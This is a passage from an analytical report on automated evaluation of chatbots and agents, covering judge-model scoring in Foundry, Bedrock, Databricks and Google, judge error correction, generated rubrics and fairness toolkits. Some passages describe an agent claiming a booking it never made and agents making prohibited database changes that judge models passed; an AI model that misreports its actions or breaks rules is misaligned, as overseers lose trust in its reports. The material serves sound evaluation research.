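Microsoft advises users to think of groundedness as precision, meaning that the reply contains nothing from outside the documents, and to use Response Completeness to detect omissions. Yet both versions of the .NET scale deduct a point for omissions, and the version that includes the question also penalizes replies that don't answer it. If the chatbot writes, "I can't find that in our help pages, so I'll pass you to a colleague," the reply could get a 2 and fail even though it makes no unsupported claim about the policy. A team trying to raise its groundedness score might then discourage the chatbot from saying that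 it can't find an answer.

### What gets through at 3

In one of the .NET prompt's examples, a festival starts on June 5 and features international musicians, but the reply says it starts on July 5 and features local artists. The prompt gives this reply a 3 when the question is included. If Foundry's judge follows the same scale, a reply with the wrong date and performers passes at the default mark, and a chatbot reply that promised the retailer's customers 60 days for returns instead of 30 would pass too.

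Without the question, the festival reply contradicts the documents and should get a 2, which fails. But a reply with an invented detail can now pass. In the prompt's example about a new smartphone, a reply that correctly describes the display and battery but adds that the phone comes with a free case gets a 3.

Both replies would fail in the .NET library, because *EvaluationMetricExtensions.cs* sets the minimum passing score at 4. That file describes a 3 as "Average" and a 4 as "Good". Microsoft's two defaults for the same label on the same scale therefore give these replies opposite results.

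Microsoft added pass marks to its Python library in March 2025. The release notes, *Azure/azure-sdk-for-python azure-ai-evaluation_1.4.0* (2025), say the defaults are there "for backward compatibility". That is a sensible reason to keep a default, but it isn't evidence that a score of 3 separates acceptable replies from unacceptable ones. The retailer can set the mark at 4 and, if it has saved the scores, apply the new mark to earlier runs without paying for the judge again.

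Groundedness Pro is a stricter alternative that runs on Microsoft's content safety service. According to Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators (classic)*, it returns true only if the documents support everything in the reply. By that definition, it should reject both the wrong festival date and the free case.

The safety evaluators for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm also use 3 as the threshold, but lower scores are better. They rate severity from 0 to 7, and a reply passes if it scores 3 or less. On the hate and unfairness scale, scores of 2 and 3 cover negative remarks about individuals that don't refer to a social group, so a reply that called a customer an idiot would pass. This is consistent with the label, since rudeness isn't hate, but none of the other nine safety evaluators covers ordinary rudeness, which Perspective's toxicity score did include.

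### What the data fields leave out

A judge model can use only the text in its prompt and what it learned in training, so the required fields limit what each evaluator can detect.

| Evaluator | Required fields | Information the judge or formula lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Question, reply | The help pages and the correct answer |
| Groundedness | Reply and documents, or question and reply | The correct answer, and whether the documents are current |
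| Retrieval | Question, retrieved text | Better pages that the search missed |
| Response Completeness | Reply, correct answer | The documents the chatbot used |
| Document Retrieval | Relevance labels, retrieved documents | The reply |
| Task Completion | Question, reply | Anything that happened outside the supplied record |

A chatbot that faithfully repeats an outdated help page therefore passes Groundedness. The evaluator has no field for the current policy or the date of the page, so even a perfect judge would pass the answer. Response Completeness could reveal the error, but only if someone had written a correct answer with the current return period.

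Relevance has a similar limitation. Microsoft describes it as covering accuracy and completeness as well as relevance, but its required fields don't include the retailer's policy. A judge can use general knowledge to mark "Marie Curie was born in Paris" as wrong, but it cannot check how long this retailer accepts returns, so a confident answer of 60 days could get full marks whether or not it is correct.

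When an agent takes actions, the way a team records the conversation affects whether a judge model can tell what the agent did. Microsoft's *Agent evaluators* describes evaluators that accept a question and a reply as plain text. In one example, the reply confirms a flight to Paris. A judge for Task Completion can't tell from that text whether the agent booked anything. A longer version of the example includes the agent's tool calls, which are the requests it sent to other software. The agent searches for flights, finds one and announces that it has booked it, without calling a booking tool. Microsoft wrote the example to explain the data format, so it doesn't show how the evaluator would score this reply. But a judge would need a similar record of tool calls to have any chance of noticing a refund that the chatbot never issued.

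Microsoft also advises against using Groundedness and several tool evaluators when the conversation includes calls to Azure AI Search, SharePoint, Bing or web search, because Foundry has limited support for these tools. Companies commonly use Azure AI Search and SharePoint to search their own documents, which is when groundedness matters most. Foundry fully supports File Search and user-defined tools.

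The Hate and Unfairness evaluator scores one exchange at a time. It can flag a slur, but it could miss a chatbot that approved refunds more readily for customers with English names, because each reply could look polite and reasonable on its own. Someone would have to compare replies across groups to find the unequal treatment.

### How judge errors change the result

Judges also make mistakes when they have all the information they need. Suppose 70 of the chatbot's 100 answers are good, and the judge passes 95% of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones.

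| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 66.5 | 3.5 | 70 |
| Bad answers | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 78.5 | 21.5 | 100 |

The judge reports a pass rate of 78.5%, which is 8.5 points too high. A team that knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. Let p be the true share of good answers, s the share of good answers that the judge passes, f the share of bad answers that it passes, and q the pass rate it reports. Then

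q = sp + f(1 − p),

and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

Here p is (0.785 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or 0.70. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate what share of people have a disease when the test for it is imperfect.

Whether the reported rate is too high or too low depends on how many of the chatbot's answers are good. If 95 of the 100 answers were good, the same judge would report about 92%, which is too low. Judge error also makes improvements look smaller. The reported rate rises by only s − f, or 0.55 points, for each point of real improvement, so a gain of 10 points appears as 5.5.

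People have to label a sample of answers to estimate s and f, and a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the retailer's staff find 30 bad answers and the judge passes 12 of them, the estimated f is 40%, with a 95% margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The corrected estimate would be 75% if f were 30% and 63% if f were 50%. The labeled answers also need to resemble the ones the team wants to score, because a judge that is good at spotting invented products may be bad at spotting wrong dates. If s and f are almost equal, the judge barely distinguishes good answers from bad ones, and no formula can reliably correct its scores.

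Labeling also shows which kinds of answers the judge gets wrong. Microsoft advises teams to adjust an evaluator when its results don't match human feedback. After each adjustment, the team has to estimate s and f again.

### Tests of packaged and custom judges

Microsoft has studied whether scores from the evaluators that Foundry customers use most match human judgments, stay the same when the judge runs again, and agree across judge models. Later tests show that an evaluator can have some of these properties without the others.

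The most informative test of Foundry's own evaluators comes from Kim and Qardahji (2026), in *Microsoft-Decision-1 as a judge in Foundry Evaluations*. They ran the same evaluators on the same labeled checks with 13 judges. Twelve were ordinary chat models, and the other was Microsoft's Decision-1, which returns a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing an explanation.

| Judge | Good replies passed | Bad replies caught | Reported pass rate if 70% are good |
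|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-1, default cutoff of 0.75 | 70% | 78% | 56% |
| Decision-1, cutoff of 0.5 | 79% | 69% | 65% |
| Four GPT chat judges | 78–80% | 75–78% | 61–64% |

The last column applies the formula above. These judges rejected at least a fifth of good replies, so they would make the retailer's chatbot look worse than it is, whereas the judge in the invented example made it look better. Changing Decision-1's cutoff alone would move the reported rate by 9 points. Kim and Qardahji found that results varied a lot by evaluator, so a team shouldn't use these overall figures to correct its own groundedness scores.

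Repeat runs were much more reassuring. When Kim and Qardahji repeated 942 checks, Decision-1 changed its verdict on 1.8%, GPT-5.5 on 3.5% and GPT-4.1 mini on 5.0%. Decision-1 also cost $0.12 per 1,000 evaluator calls, compared with $0.70 to $34.39 for the chat judges. But stable or confident verdicts can still be wrong. Of the 241 pass-or-fail verdicts with probabilities within 0.15 of the default cutoff, only 51% were correct, about the same as chance, compared with 74% of the rest. A team could therefore send the borderline cases to human reviewers.

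Each evaluator normally needs its own call to the judge, which adds to the cost. Elshafey, Mahmoudzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluate More, Spend Less*, combined five or six Foundry evaluators in one call and tested the result with nine judge models. Their reference data included 300 dialogues with labels for faithful and invented replies, and 200 tasks in which software could check the agent's actions. Combining the calls cut the text sent to the judge by 61% to 71%. The strongest judges kept stable quality on several important evaluators, but the researchers still recommend separate calls for criteria that are sensitive to the kind of workload. Cheaper judging could help teams test more replies, and it also makes it cheap to add another built-in evaluator.

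*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports a less favorable result. Im ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a retailer, and recorded every change the agent made to the database. A benchmark can compare the final database with the correct one, but a company with real customers has no correct version to compare against and often relies on a judge model that reads the transcript. The judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the database comparison on only 56.2% of conversations.

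In 11 of the conversations, the agent made a change that the rules prohibited. The judge passed at least 10 of them, even when Im supplied the written policy, and a stronger judge passed 6. A simple rule caught all 11 by checking whether the agent should have changed the database and whether it did. Im used a purpose-built judge rather than Foundry's Task Completion, so the percentages may not apply to it. Still, the retailer could write a similar rule for refunds in an afternoon, and it wouldn't need a judge model.

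Tuning can make judges much more useful. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes 21 evaluators that monitor MagicSchool's AI tools for schools. At first, only 0.6% of the flags pointed to a real problem. As with Perspective's scores, most flags can be false simply because real problems are rare. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful and the judge wrongly flags 5% of the others, there will be about 50 false alarms for every harmful reply.

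MagicSchool's team ran each judge several times and flagged a reply only if every run failed it. The team also chose a different judge model for each evaluator and made the criteria more lenient. The share of flags that were correct rose to 49%, and all 21 evaluators still caught every case in a synthetic set of very serious failures. The more lenient criteria could have let milder problems through, which that set wasn't designed to test for. The improvement took work that a team would skip if it accepted a vendor's prompt, judge and pass mark.

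### The same labels at Amazon and Databricks

Amazon and Databricks, which sells a platform for data and AI, also offer built-in judges. The table compares Foundry's menu with the 11 metrics that Amazon lists for Bedrock's judge jobs and the metrics in Databricks' *Built-in LLM judges*.

| Quality | Foundry | Bedrock | Databricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support from documents | Groundedness, from 1 to 5 with a pass at 3 | Faithfulness, which looks for information that isn't in the prompt | RetrievalGroundedness, yes or no |
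| Relevance | Relevance, which also covers accuracy and completeness | Relevance to the prompt | Direct relevance to the request |
| Completeness | Coverage of a correct answer that the user supplies | Whether the reply answers every question in the prompt, with a correct answer optional | Whether the agent addressed every question in the conversation |
| Correctness | No judge with this name | Correctness, with a correct answer optional | Correctness, with a correct answer required |
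| Coherence | Consistency and flow | Gaps, inconsistencies and contradictions | No judge with this name |
| Harm | Separate severity scores for four kinds of content, plus other checks | Harmfulness and Stereotyping | Safety |
| Tool use | Tool Call Accuracy and four narrower checks | A separate menu for agents, AgentCore | ToolCallCorrectness, with expected calls required, and ToolCallEfficiency |
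| Whole conversation | Task Completion | Also in AgentCore's remit | UserFrustration, KnowledgeRetention and others |

All three menus include relevance, support from documents and some form of harm, but the platforms compute these scores differently. In an example from Databricks' *Groundedness judge & scorer*, the documents say that Databricks created MLflow, a software project, and give the year it became open source. The reply adds that MLflow has more than 10,000 contributors. Databricks returns "no" if a reply contains invented information, so this one should fail. On the .NET scale that omits the question, an accurate reply with an unsupported addition gets a 3, which would meet Foundry's default pass mark.

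The data requirements also differ. MLflow's *RetrievalGroundedness judge* needs a trace, a log of the steps the system performed, that includes at least one search for documents, whereas Foundry can score a row that someone typed into a file. A team on Databricks therefore has to connect the test to its system first, which is more work but makes the test more likely to cover what the system actually retrieved.

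Completeness differs even more between the two platforms. Suppose a customer asks how long the return period is and who pays the postage. The chatbot answers both questions but doesn't mention that the customer needs a receipt. On Bedrock, with no correct answer supplied, the reply is complete because it addresses both questions. On Foundry, it is incomplete if the correct answer mentions the receipt. A company that moved from Bedrock to Foundry could see its completeness score fall even if the chatbot stayed the same.

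The menus also consist mostly of tests that don't need correct answers. Only three of Databricks' 17 built-in judges require them, and none of Bedrock's 11 do. This supports the suspicion that platforms favor tests that are easy to run. But it could also reflect what customers can use. Many teams have thousands of conversations and hardly any reference answers, so a judge that doesn't need them may be the only systematic test available.

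### Microsoft's advice to write a rubric

In its announcement of Foundry's monitoring tools, Microsoft presents the built-in evaluators as covering "the most critical quality and safety dimensions" for agents in use. But Microsoft's *Rubric evaluators (preview)* tells users to make a custom rubric their primary measure of quality and to add built-in evaluators for risks the rubric doesn't cover, such as ungrounded answers. *Continuous improvement of agents and the evolution of evaluations* (Jaloza, 2026) also recommends task-specific criteria refined by experts in the field. Foundry can draft a rubric from an agent's instructions.

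A rubric brings its own pass mark. The judge rates each criterion from 1 to 5, and Foundry takes the weighted average and converts it to a scale that ends at 1. Microsoft's two worked examples imply the formula

score = Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ / (5 Σᵢ wᵢ),

where rᵢ is the rating on criterion i and wᵢ is its weight. The lowest possible score is therefore 0.2, and the default pass mark of 0.5 corresponds to an average rating of 2.5, which is lower than the 3 that Groundedness requires.

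Averaging can also hide a serious failure. In Microsoft's sample rubric for a restaurant agent, enforcing the restaurant's rules has a weight of 5 out of a total of 31. An agent that got a 1 for the rules and a 5 for everything else would score 0.87 overall and pass easily. In Microsoft's example of a booking for 12 people at a restaurant that allows eight, the agent fails with 0.35, but only because the judge also marked it down on the other criteria. Microsoft (2026) acknowledges this problem and now offers a checklist in which a reply must meet every applicable criterion.

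The same announcement describes a case very similar to the retailer's, in which a reviewer notices that a reply about a refund left out the 30-day deadline and the processing time of five to seven business days. The team can turn that comment into a rubric for that one test case and check whether the next version of the agent includes both facts. The rubric can catch an omission in a reply that could pass Relevance and Groundedness, but only after a person has read the reply and knows what was missing.

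A custom metric can also be worse than a built-in one. Microsoft's sample code for the Agent Framework includes a check called `is_helpful`, which passes any reply of more than ten words. It is meant to demonstrate the syntax, but a team that copied it would reject "You have 30 days" and accept a long refusal.

It is unclear how many teams follow the advice to write their own criteria. Microsoft's *Making evaluations cost-efficient* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of judge calls a day on Foundry, but that total doesn't separate built-in evaluators from custom ones. It also reports roughly a dozen judge calls for each batch run. If a run uses the four evaluators that the portal preselects, and each evaluator makes one call per reply, a dozen calls would cover only three replies. Some of these runs may be quick trials or automatic checks, but if the figure is typical, many teams are testing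 too few replies to learn much, whichever evaluators they choose.

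## Google: criteria generated for each prompt

Google Cloud's Gen AI evaluation service has a model write a separate set of pass-or-fail criteria for each prompt, and a judge model checks the reply against them. Google Cloud's *Evaluation overview* calls these criteria *adaptive rubrics* and lists them as the recommended method. Foundry, by contrast, can draft one rubric from an agent's instructions and apply it to every reply.

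The service is now part of the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, although its code still uses the older name Vertex AI. Google's *Agent and model evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA* (2026) reports more than 20 ready-made metrics. One of them, General Quality, uses adaptive rubrics, and Google Cloud's *Define your evaluation metrics* recommends starting with it "as the default". Users who work in code still have to name the metric, so for them General Quality is recommended rather than preselected.

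### One refund request, step by step

In Google's example, the prompt asks for an optimistic, four-sentence summary of an article about renewable energy. The generated criteria require the reply to summarize the article, have exactly four sentences and keep an optimistic tone. The reply ends with a sentence about problems with the power grid, so the judge fails it on tone. It passes two of the three criteria, so it scores 66.7%.

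Suppose the online retailer's prompt contains the returns policy (a full refund within 30 days with the original receipt) and a message from a customer who bought shoes 20 days ago and can't find the receipt. The retailer's support staff follow an unwritten rule of accepting an order number instead.

Reply A says that the customer is within the 30 days but needs the receipt, and suggests searching old emails for it. Reply B says the same about the time limit and the receipt, then adds that the order number will do. The criteria and verdicts below are invented, but they follow Google's procedure.

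| Criterion | Could the generator know it? | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the 30-day limit hasn't passed | Yes, from the policy and the message | Pass | Pass |
| Mentions the receipt requirement | Yes, from the policy | Pass | Pass |
| Makes no exceptions to the policy | Yes, from the policy | Pass | Fail |
| Suggests a next step | Yes, as general good practice | Pass | Pass |
| Is polite | Yes, as general good practice | Pass | Pass |
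| Accepts the order number instead | No, the rule is unwritten | Not checked | Not checked |

Reply A scores 100% and Reply B scores 80%, although staff would have sent Reply B. The criterion about exceptions is reasonable for anyone who has read only the written policy, so the judge made no mistake.

The retailer can try to correct this by adding the rule as a *guideline*, an instruction in ordinary language that the generator takes into account. The generator could then add the criterion in the last row and change the criterion about exceptions to allow for the order number. If it did both, Reply B would pass all six criteria and Reply A would score 83%. If it only added the new criterion, both replies would score 83%.

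The pass rate gives every criterion equal weight. A reply that promised 60 days for returns but met the other four original criteria would score 80%, the same as Reply B. The criteria may also differ between runs if the team generates them afresh each time. Google advises teams comparing two models to test both against the same generated set, which they can save and reuse.

Metrics also change between versions. According to Google Cloud's *Details for managed rubric-based metrics*, users get the latest version unless they choose an earlier one. In the first version of the Safety metric, a score of 1 means that a reply is safe, but in the third it means that the reply violates at least one policy. After the update, a team that automatically released replies with a score of 1 would release only the unsafe ones.

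### What the generator can read

General Quality requires only the prompt and the reply. If the retailer uploads its customers' questions without the help pages that the chatbot retrieved, the generator doesn't receive the 30-day limit and can't write a criterion about it.

Google's metrics for agents also use the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and, in some cases, a record of the tool calls. Multi-turn Task Success checks the agent's replies for outcomes and confirmations rather than checking specific tool calls, so a chatbot that confirmed a refund it never issued might pass. A separate metric, Multi-turn Tool Use Quality, evaluates the calls.

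Google can also generate the test cases from the agent's instructions and tools. This saves time, but a team that uses both features gets its questions and its criteria from the same text. If the instructions don't mention lost receipts, the test may never include a customer who has lost one.

Besides writing guidelines, a team that wants more control can review the generated criteria before using them, or supply its own. For one agent metric, Final Response Reference Free, it has to supply them. It can also write a custom evaluator, either as a judge prompt with its own rating scale or as a Python function. A function that runs on Google's servers has no network access, so to check whether a refund went through, the retailer would have to include the payment record in the uploaded data.

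Google recommends trying guidelines before writing a custom fixed rubric. This is sensible for a team with little time, but Google's generator still determines how the guidelines become criteria.

### How generated criteria compare with human ones

Human-written criteria are expensive. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 medical conversations in the HealthBench benchmark, or about ten per conversation. Few companies could do that for their own product, so it matters how much they lose by letting a model write the criteria.

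*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 1,147 pairs of replies with a recorded human preference. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria from each request, without seeing the replies, and a senior reviewer combined their lists. Judge models then chose the better reply with no criteria, with criteria they had written themselves, or with the human ones; random guessing would be right half the time.

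| Judge model | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Generating more criteria didn't help. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two human criteria per pair, so a team may get much of the benefit from a very short list.

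The models recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, depending on the generation method. In one case, a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human criteria required the reply to ask for the rate. The generated criteria checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred a reply that had assumed 3%.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse reply was longer or better formatted, so the gap of 22 to 28 points is probably larger than a team would see on ordinary prompts. Generated criteria may still do harm there. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on three more general benchmarks, where it averaged 87.0% with no criteria and 78.5% with its own.

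Sun and colleagues also closed most of the gap on RubricBench. They used tens of thousands of human preferences between replies to build a bank of criteria that separated good replies from slightly worse ones. The judge was 82.8% accurate with this bank, compared with 83.1% with human criteria and 59.0% with its own. The learned and human criteria still led to different verdicts on 26.8% of pairs, and the learned ones did worse on safety. The method also needs a large collection of preferences, which a retailer with a new chatbot does not have. The result may overstate the method's accuracy, because RubricBench takes some of its pairs from the same collection used to build the bank, although the researchers removed overlapping text before training.

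*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without human preferences. It compares replies from a stronger and a weaker model, removes criteria that the weaker model meets clearly more often, and searches for missing ones. Its rubrics agreed with expert rubrics 9% better than the best rival method's did. But the method can't be expected to find the order-number rule, because neither model would have access to it.

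This kind of missing knowledge also affects schools. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) compares human and generated rubrics for scoring students' short answers. On one dataset, the human rubrics focused on how many scientific questions a student asked and whether they varied, while the generated ones emphasized depth of understanding and specific biological concepts. Both are reasonable to grade, but a model can't infer from the answers which one the teacher cares about.

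Giving the generator human examples or rules seems to help. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports better criteria when the model first sees rubrics that people wrote for similar questions, though the generated criteria still fall short of human ones. For *FinAutoRubric* (2026), Lee, Yun and colleagues had finance experts write reusable guidance, which AI agents applied to each new question. They argue that banks and funds need their own standards because their compliance rules, data and definitions of risk differ. In a blind review, analysts preferred the resulting rubrics to those of other generators. This is encouraging, but the evidence is not independent because the analysts worked in-house and a company led the research.

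### People revise their criteria as they grade

An unwritten rule can go into the guidelines only if someone remembers it. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that people often work out what they want only after they see a model's output. The paper calls this *criteria drift*.

The EvalGen study recruited nine practitioners through Twitter, all with experience building products on language models. They had up to 40 minutes with EvalGen to evaluate a prompt that extracts up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and describes each in a sentence. In EvalGen, GPT-4 suggests criteria and the user marks outputs as good or bad. The tool then searches for automatic checks whose results match those marks.

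Eight of the nine participants were pleased with the suggested criteria, and one said they helped with "writer's block". But five wanted to add criteria when they met new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two, for example, began by requiring every extracted item to be a proper noun, then decided most would be enough. This could mean they had understood the task better, or had lowered their standards to suit the model.

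Nine volunteers are too few to estimate how common criteria drift is. They were also mostly grading someone else's task, so some of the changes may reflect unfamiliarity with it. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, but they didn't run longer sessions to check.

In a separate test, the researchers compared EvalGen with a fully automatic tool on 100 product descriptions written by a model. The automatic tool produced nine checks, which caught 49% of the bad descriptions. EvalGen, using criteria the researchers chose themselves, produced four checks, which caught 73%. Both sets wrongly rejected 39% of the good descriptions. On a second task, using medical transcripts, EvalGen needed fewer checks but caught no more errors.

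Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, later looked for the same effect in nutrition and mathematics teaching. Ten experts and ten lay users wrote criteria for three prompts in their field, and five models did so for both fields. Each wrote criteria first from the prompt alone and then after seeing three replies.

The models wrote many criteria, but most were generic. Before seeing any replies, they wrote an average of ten criteria about dietary information, compared with five from the dietitians. For a question about breakfast cereal, one model wrote a criterion requiring a detailed assessment of added sugar, while a dietitian set a limit of 20% of the recommended daily value. These were older models given a minimal prompt, so newer ones might be more specific.

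Experts and lay users both changed their criteria after reading the replies, as Shankar and colleagues had found. One dietitian saw a reply recommend diets they considered potentially harmful and added a criterion to exclude them. The models tended to turn what was already in the replies into criteria. People sometimes did this too, for instance by asking for bullet points after seeing a reply that used them. Revision can therefore fill gaps in a list of criteria, but it can also turn features of the model's usual output into requirements.

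Google's generator writes the criteria from the prompt, before the judge checks the reply. This reduces the second risk, but the criteria don't improve in response to unexpected errors. A team that revises the criteria by hand must regrade its earlier replies to tell whether the chatbot improved or the standard changed. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes one way to separate the two. The study used a set of control ideas to estimate how far people's ratings had shifted between two rounds, then corrected the scores of the AI system's new ideas.

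### From a fixed list to a generator

Generated criteria widen what an organization measures when the prompt states what a good reply needs. Bedrock's and Foundry's lists have no check for this retailer's 30-day limit, but Google's generator can write one in seconds.

Google still influences what gets measured, because it chooses the generator and the kinds of criteria the generator produces. General Quality, for example, covers criteria such as instruction following, formatting, tone and style. A generator's design can also greatly affect how many criteria it produces. The five methods that Zhang and colleagues analyzed averaged between 4.4 and 15.4 criteria per request.

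This influence is harder to see than an omission from a fixed menu. Anyone reading Bedrock's short list of robustness changes can see that it has no paraphrases. Adaptive rubrics with five criteria for each of 200 prompts contain 1,000 criteria, which would take almost three hours to read at ten seconds each. Each set also looks tailored to its prompt, so a team may assume it is complete.

Google's default is, however, unusually easy to adjust. The retailer could add the order-number rule in one sentence, whereas leaving Bedrock's defaults would take it hours. Noticing that the rule is missing is harder. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study suggested requiring everyone to look at 20 outputs before choosing criteria. If the retailer's support staff did this, they would probably object to Reply A as soon as they read it.

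## Fairness toolkits: an experiment on what a packaged metric does to its users

The documentation for Bedrock, Foundry and Google's service shows what each platform recommends, but not how the recommendations affect users. Researchers have studied this more directly with *fairness toolkits*, free software packages for checking whether a model treats groups of people differently. These toolkits mostly test models that make predictions or yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to interview a job applicant, rather than models that write text.

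### What Fairlearn and AIF360 contain

Two of the best-known toolkits are Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft Research and is now a community project, and IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360). Both offer metrics that compare a model's results between groups. They also offer *mitigation methods*, which change the training data, the training process or the model's decisions to reduce the differences. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy et al., 2022) reports that AIF360 has more than 71 metrics and nine mitigation methods. Fairlearn has fewer of both but includes a detailed guide to choosing between them.

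Two metrics show why the choice matters. *Demographic parity* requires a model to select the same share of people from every group. If Ŷ = 1 means that the model selects someone, and A is the person's group, then

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) must be the same for every group a.

*Equalized odds* also takes into account who deserved to be selected. If Y = 1 means that a person is qualified and Y = 0 that they are not, then

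P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) must be the same for every group a, both for y = 1 and for y = 0.

This probability is the *true-positive rate* when y = 1 (the share of qualified people whom the model selects) and the *false-positive rate* when y = 0 (the share of unqualified people it selects).

Suppose an employer uses a model to choose whom to interview from two groups of 100 applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
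|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 30 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 40 | 30 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 0 | 10 |
| Selection rate | 40/100 = 0.40 | 40/100 = 0.40 |
| True-positive rate | 40/50 = 0.80 | 30/30 = 1.00 |
| False-positive rate | 0/50 = 0 | 10/70 = 0.14 |

The model satisfies demographic parity perfectly, yet it rejects ten qualified people from group A and selects ten unqualified people from group B. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* defines the equalized odds difference as the larger of the gaps between groups in true-positive rate and false-positive rate, which here is 0.20. Fairlearn also offers a ratio version, which divides the lower group's rate by the higher group's for each measure and reports the smaller result. Because group A's false-positive rate is 0, that ratio is 0, the worst possible score. The same model can therefore look perfect,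 mediocre or terrible, depending on which function the user calls.

Correcting the ten errors in each group would not satisfy both metrics. A model that selected exactly the qualified applicants would have perfect equalized odds but selection rates of 50% and 30%. In general, if both groups have a true-positive rate t and a false-positive rate f, and the qualified shares are p₁ and p₂, the selection rates differ by

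(p₁ − p₂)(t − f).

When the groups have different shares of qualified people, this is zero only if t = f. The model would then select qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which would make it useless to the employer.

The appropriate metric depends on where the label "qualified" came from. If it came from managers who underrated group B, some of the ten "unqualified" people may be good candidates, and equalized odds would wrongly count selecting them as an error. If the labels are accurate, demographic parity hides that qualified people in group A have a lower chance of an interview. Fairlearn's guide explains these assumptions, but the software can't check them.

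The user also has to decide which people to compare. A study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973 found that men were more likely than women to get in overall, but only four of 85 departments showed bias against women, and six showed bias against men. The overall gap arose because women tended to apply to more competitive departments. A single parity score for the whole university would have been misleading.

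### Thirty practitioners, before and after a tutorial

In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues tested how fairness toolkits affect their users. In 2022 they recruited 30 machine-learning practitioners. Eleven had used Fairlearn, nine had used AIF360, and ten had no practical experience with fairness metrics.

The ten newcomers each had a session of about two hours. In the first task, a hospital wanted to predict which patients would return within 30 days. The researchers then gave a tutorial on either Fairlearn or AIF360, using data on credit defaults. In the second task, an insurer asked for a model to predict which people would use a lot of medical services, so that it could optimize its prices. The experienced participants did only the hospital task, with the toolkit they knew best.

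For each task, participants explored a dataset and described aloud how they would build and judge a model. The researchers supplied prewritten code for many of the steps, so programming speed mattered little. They also planted problems in the data. In the hospital data, for example, they made a patient's region closely match race, so that removing race from the data would not remove the information about it. Other problems concerned the task itself, such as whether an insurer should set prices this way at all.

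The newcomers didn't readily think about fairness during the first task. After the tutorial, they began to discuss whether the model's outputs might be unfair, how to weigh fairness metrics against accuracy, and how to reduce the differences. One said the tutorial had made them realize that "there's bias everywhere".

But many participants also took the metrics at face value. They ran every available metric without considering what each one meant, or accepted a model once a few metrics, often picked arbitrarily, reached certain values.

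| Experience with fairness | Participants | Took the toolkit at face value |
|---|---|---|
| None before the session | 10 | 6 |
| Six months to a year | 9 | 4 |
| Two years or more | 11 | 2 |

One participant trusted any toolkit that implemented its techniques correctly: "I have faith in it." By contrast, all ten participants who had discussed fairness with researchers or interdisciplinary teams chose metrics to suit the task.

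Balayn and colleagues found no evidence that the toolkits made people think more or less about wider harms, such as a model's energy use or the working conditions of the people who label its data. They also found no notable difference between users of the two toolkits. The newcomers learned from the researchers' tutorial and never saw Fairlearn's warnings about misuse, so this result doesn't show that the warnings are ineffective. Experienced Fairlearn users had more opportunity to see the warnings, but they didn't differ notably from users of the other toolkit either.

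### What the experiment shows about cause

The newcomers' interest in fairness rose within a single session, so something in the session almost certainly caused it, though it may not have been the toolkit. The tutorial explained what algorithmic fairness is as well as how to compute it, and a talk without a toolkit might have raised their interest just as much. One newcomer credited the interviewers' questions more than the toolkit. Balayn and colleagues tried to limit this influence by saving their direct questions about harms until after the second task, but they asked participants to explain their reasoning as they worked.

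The experiment also had no comparison group that did both tasks without a tutorial, and every newcomer did the hospital task first. Some of the change could therefore come from practice, or from insurance prices raising more obvious questions of fairness than hospital readmissions do.

The face-value results are even harder to attribute to the toolkit, because a newcomer who had never seen a fairness metric couldn't have taken one at face value in the first task. Six of the ten participants took the metrics at face value, which shows that they used them superficially, but not that the metrics replaced better judgment. To show replacement, the researchers would have needed to find concerns that participants raised in the first task and dropped in the second, and they reported no such loss for wider harms. The toolkit looks more like it added poor measurement than like it narrowed what participants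 considered, although ten people are too few to rule out a modest loss.

The decline from 6 in 10 to 2 in 11 suggests that experience makes people more critical. But if experience made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Experienced participants may also have been critical to begin with, which could be why they kept working on fairness. Balayn and colleagues say they cannot identify the causes with certainty and call for quantitative studies.

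They make a useful argument that toolkits were not the main influence on practice, since the methods of people who used the same toolkit varied widely with their training, experience and employers. *Harmful Impacts of ML* (Balayn and Gadiraju, 2025), a later analysis of probably the same interviews, also found no standard practice among developers.

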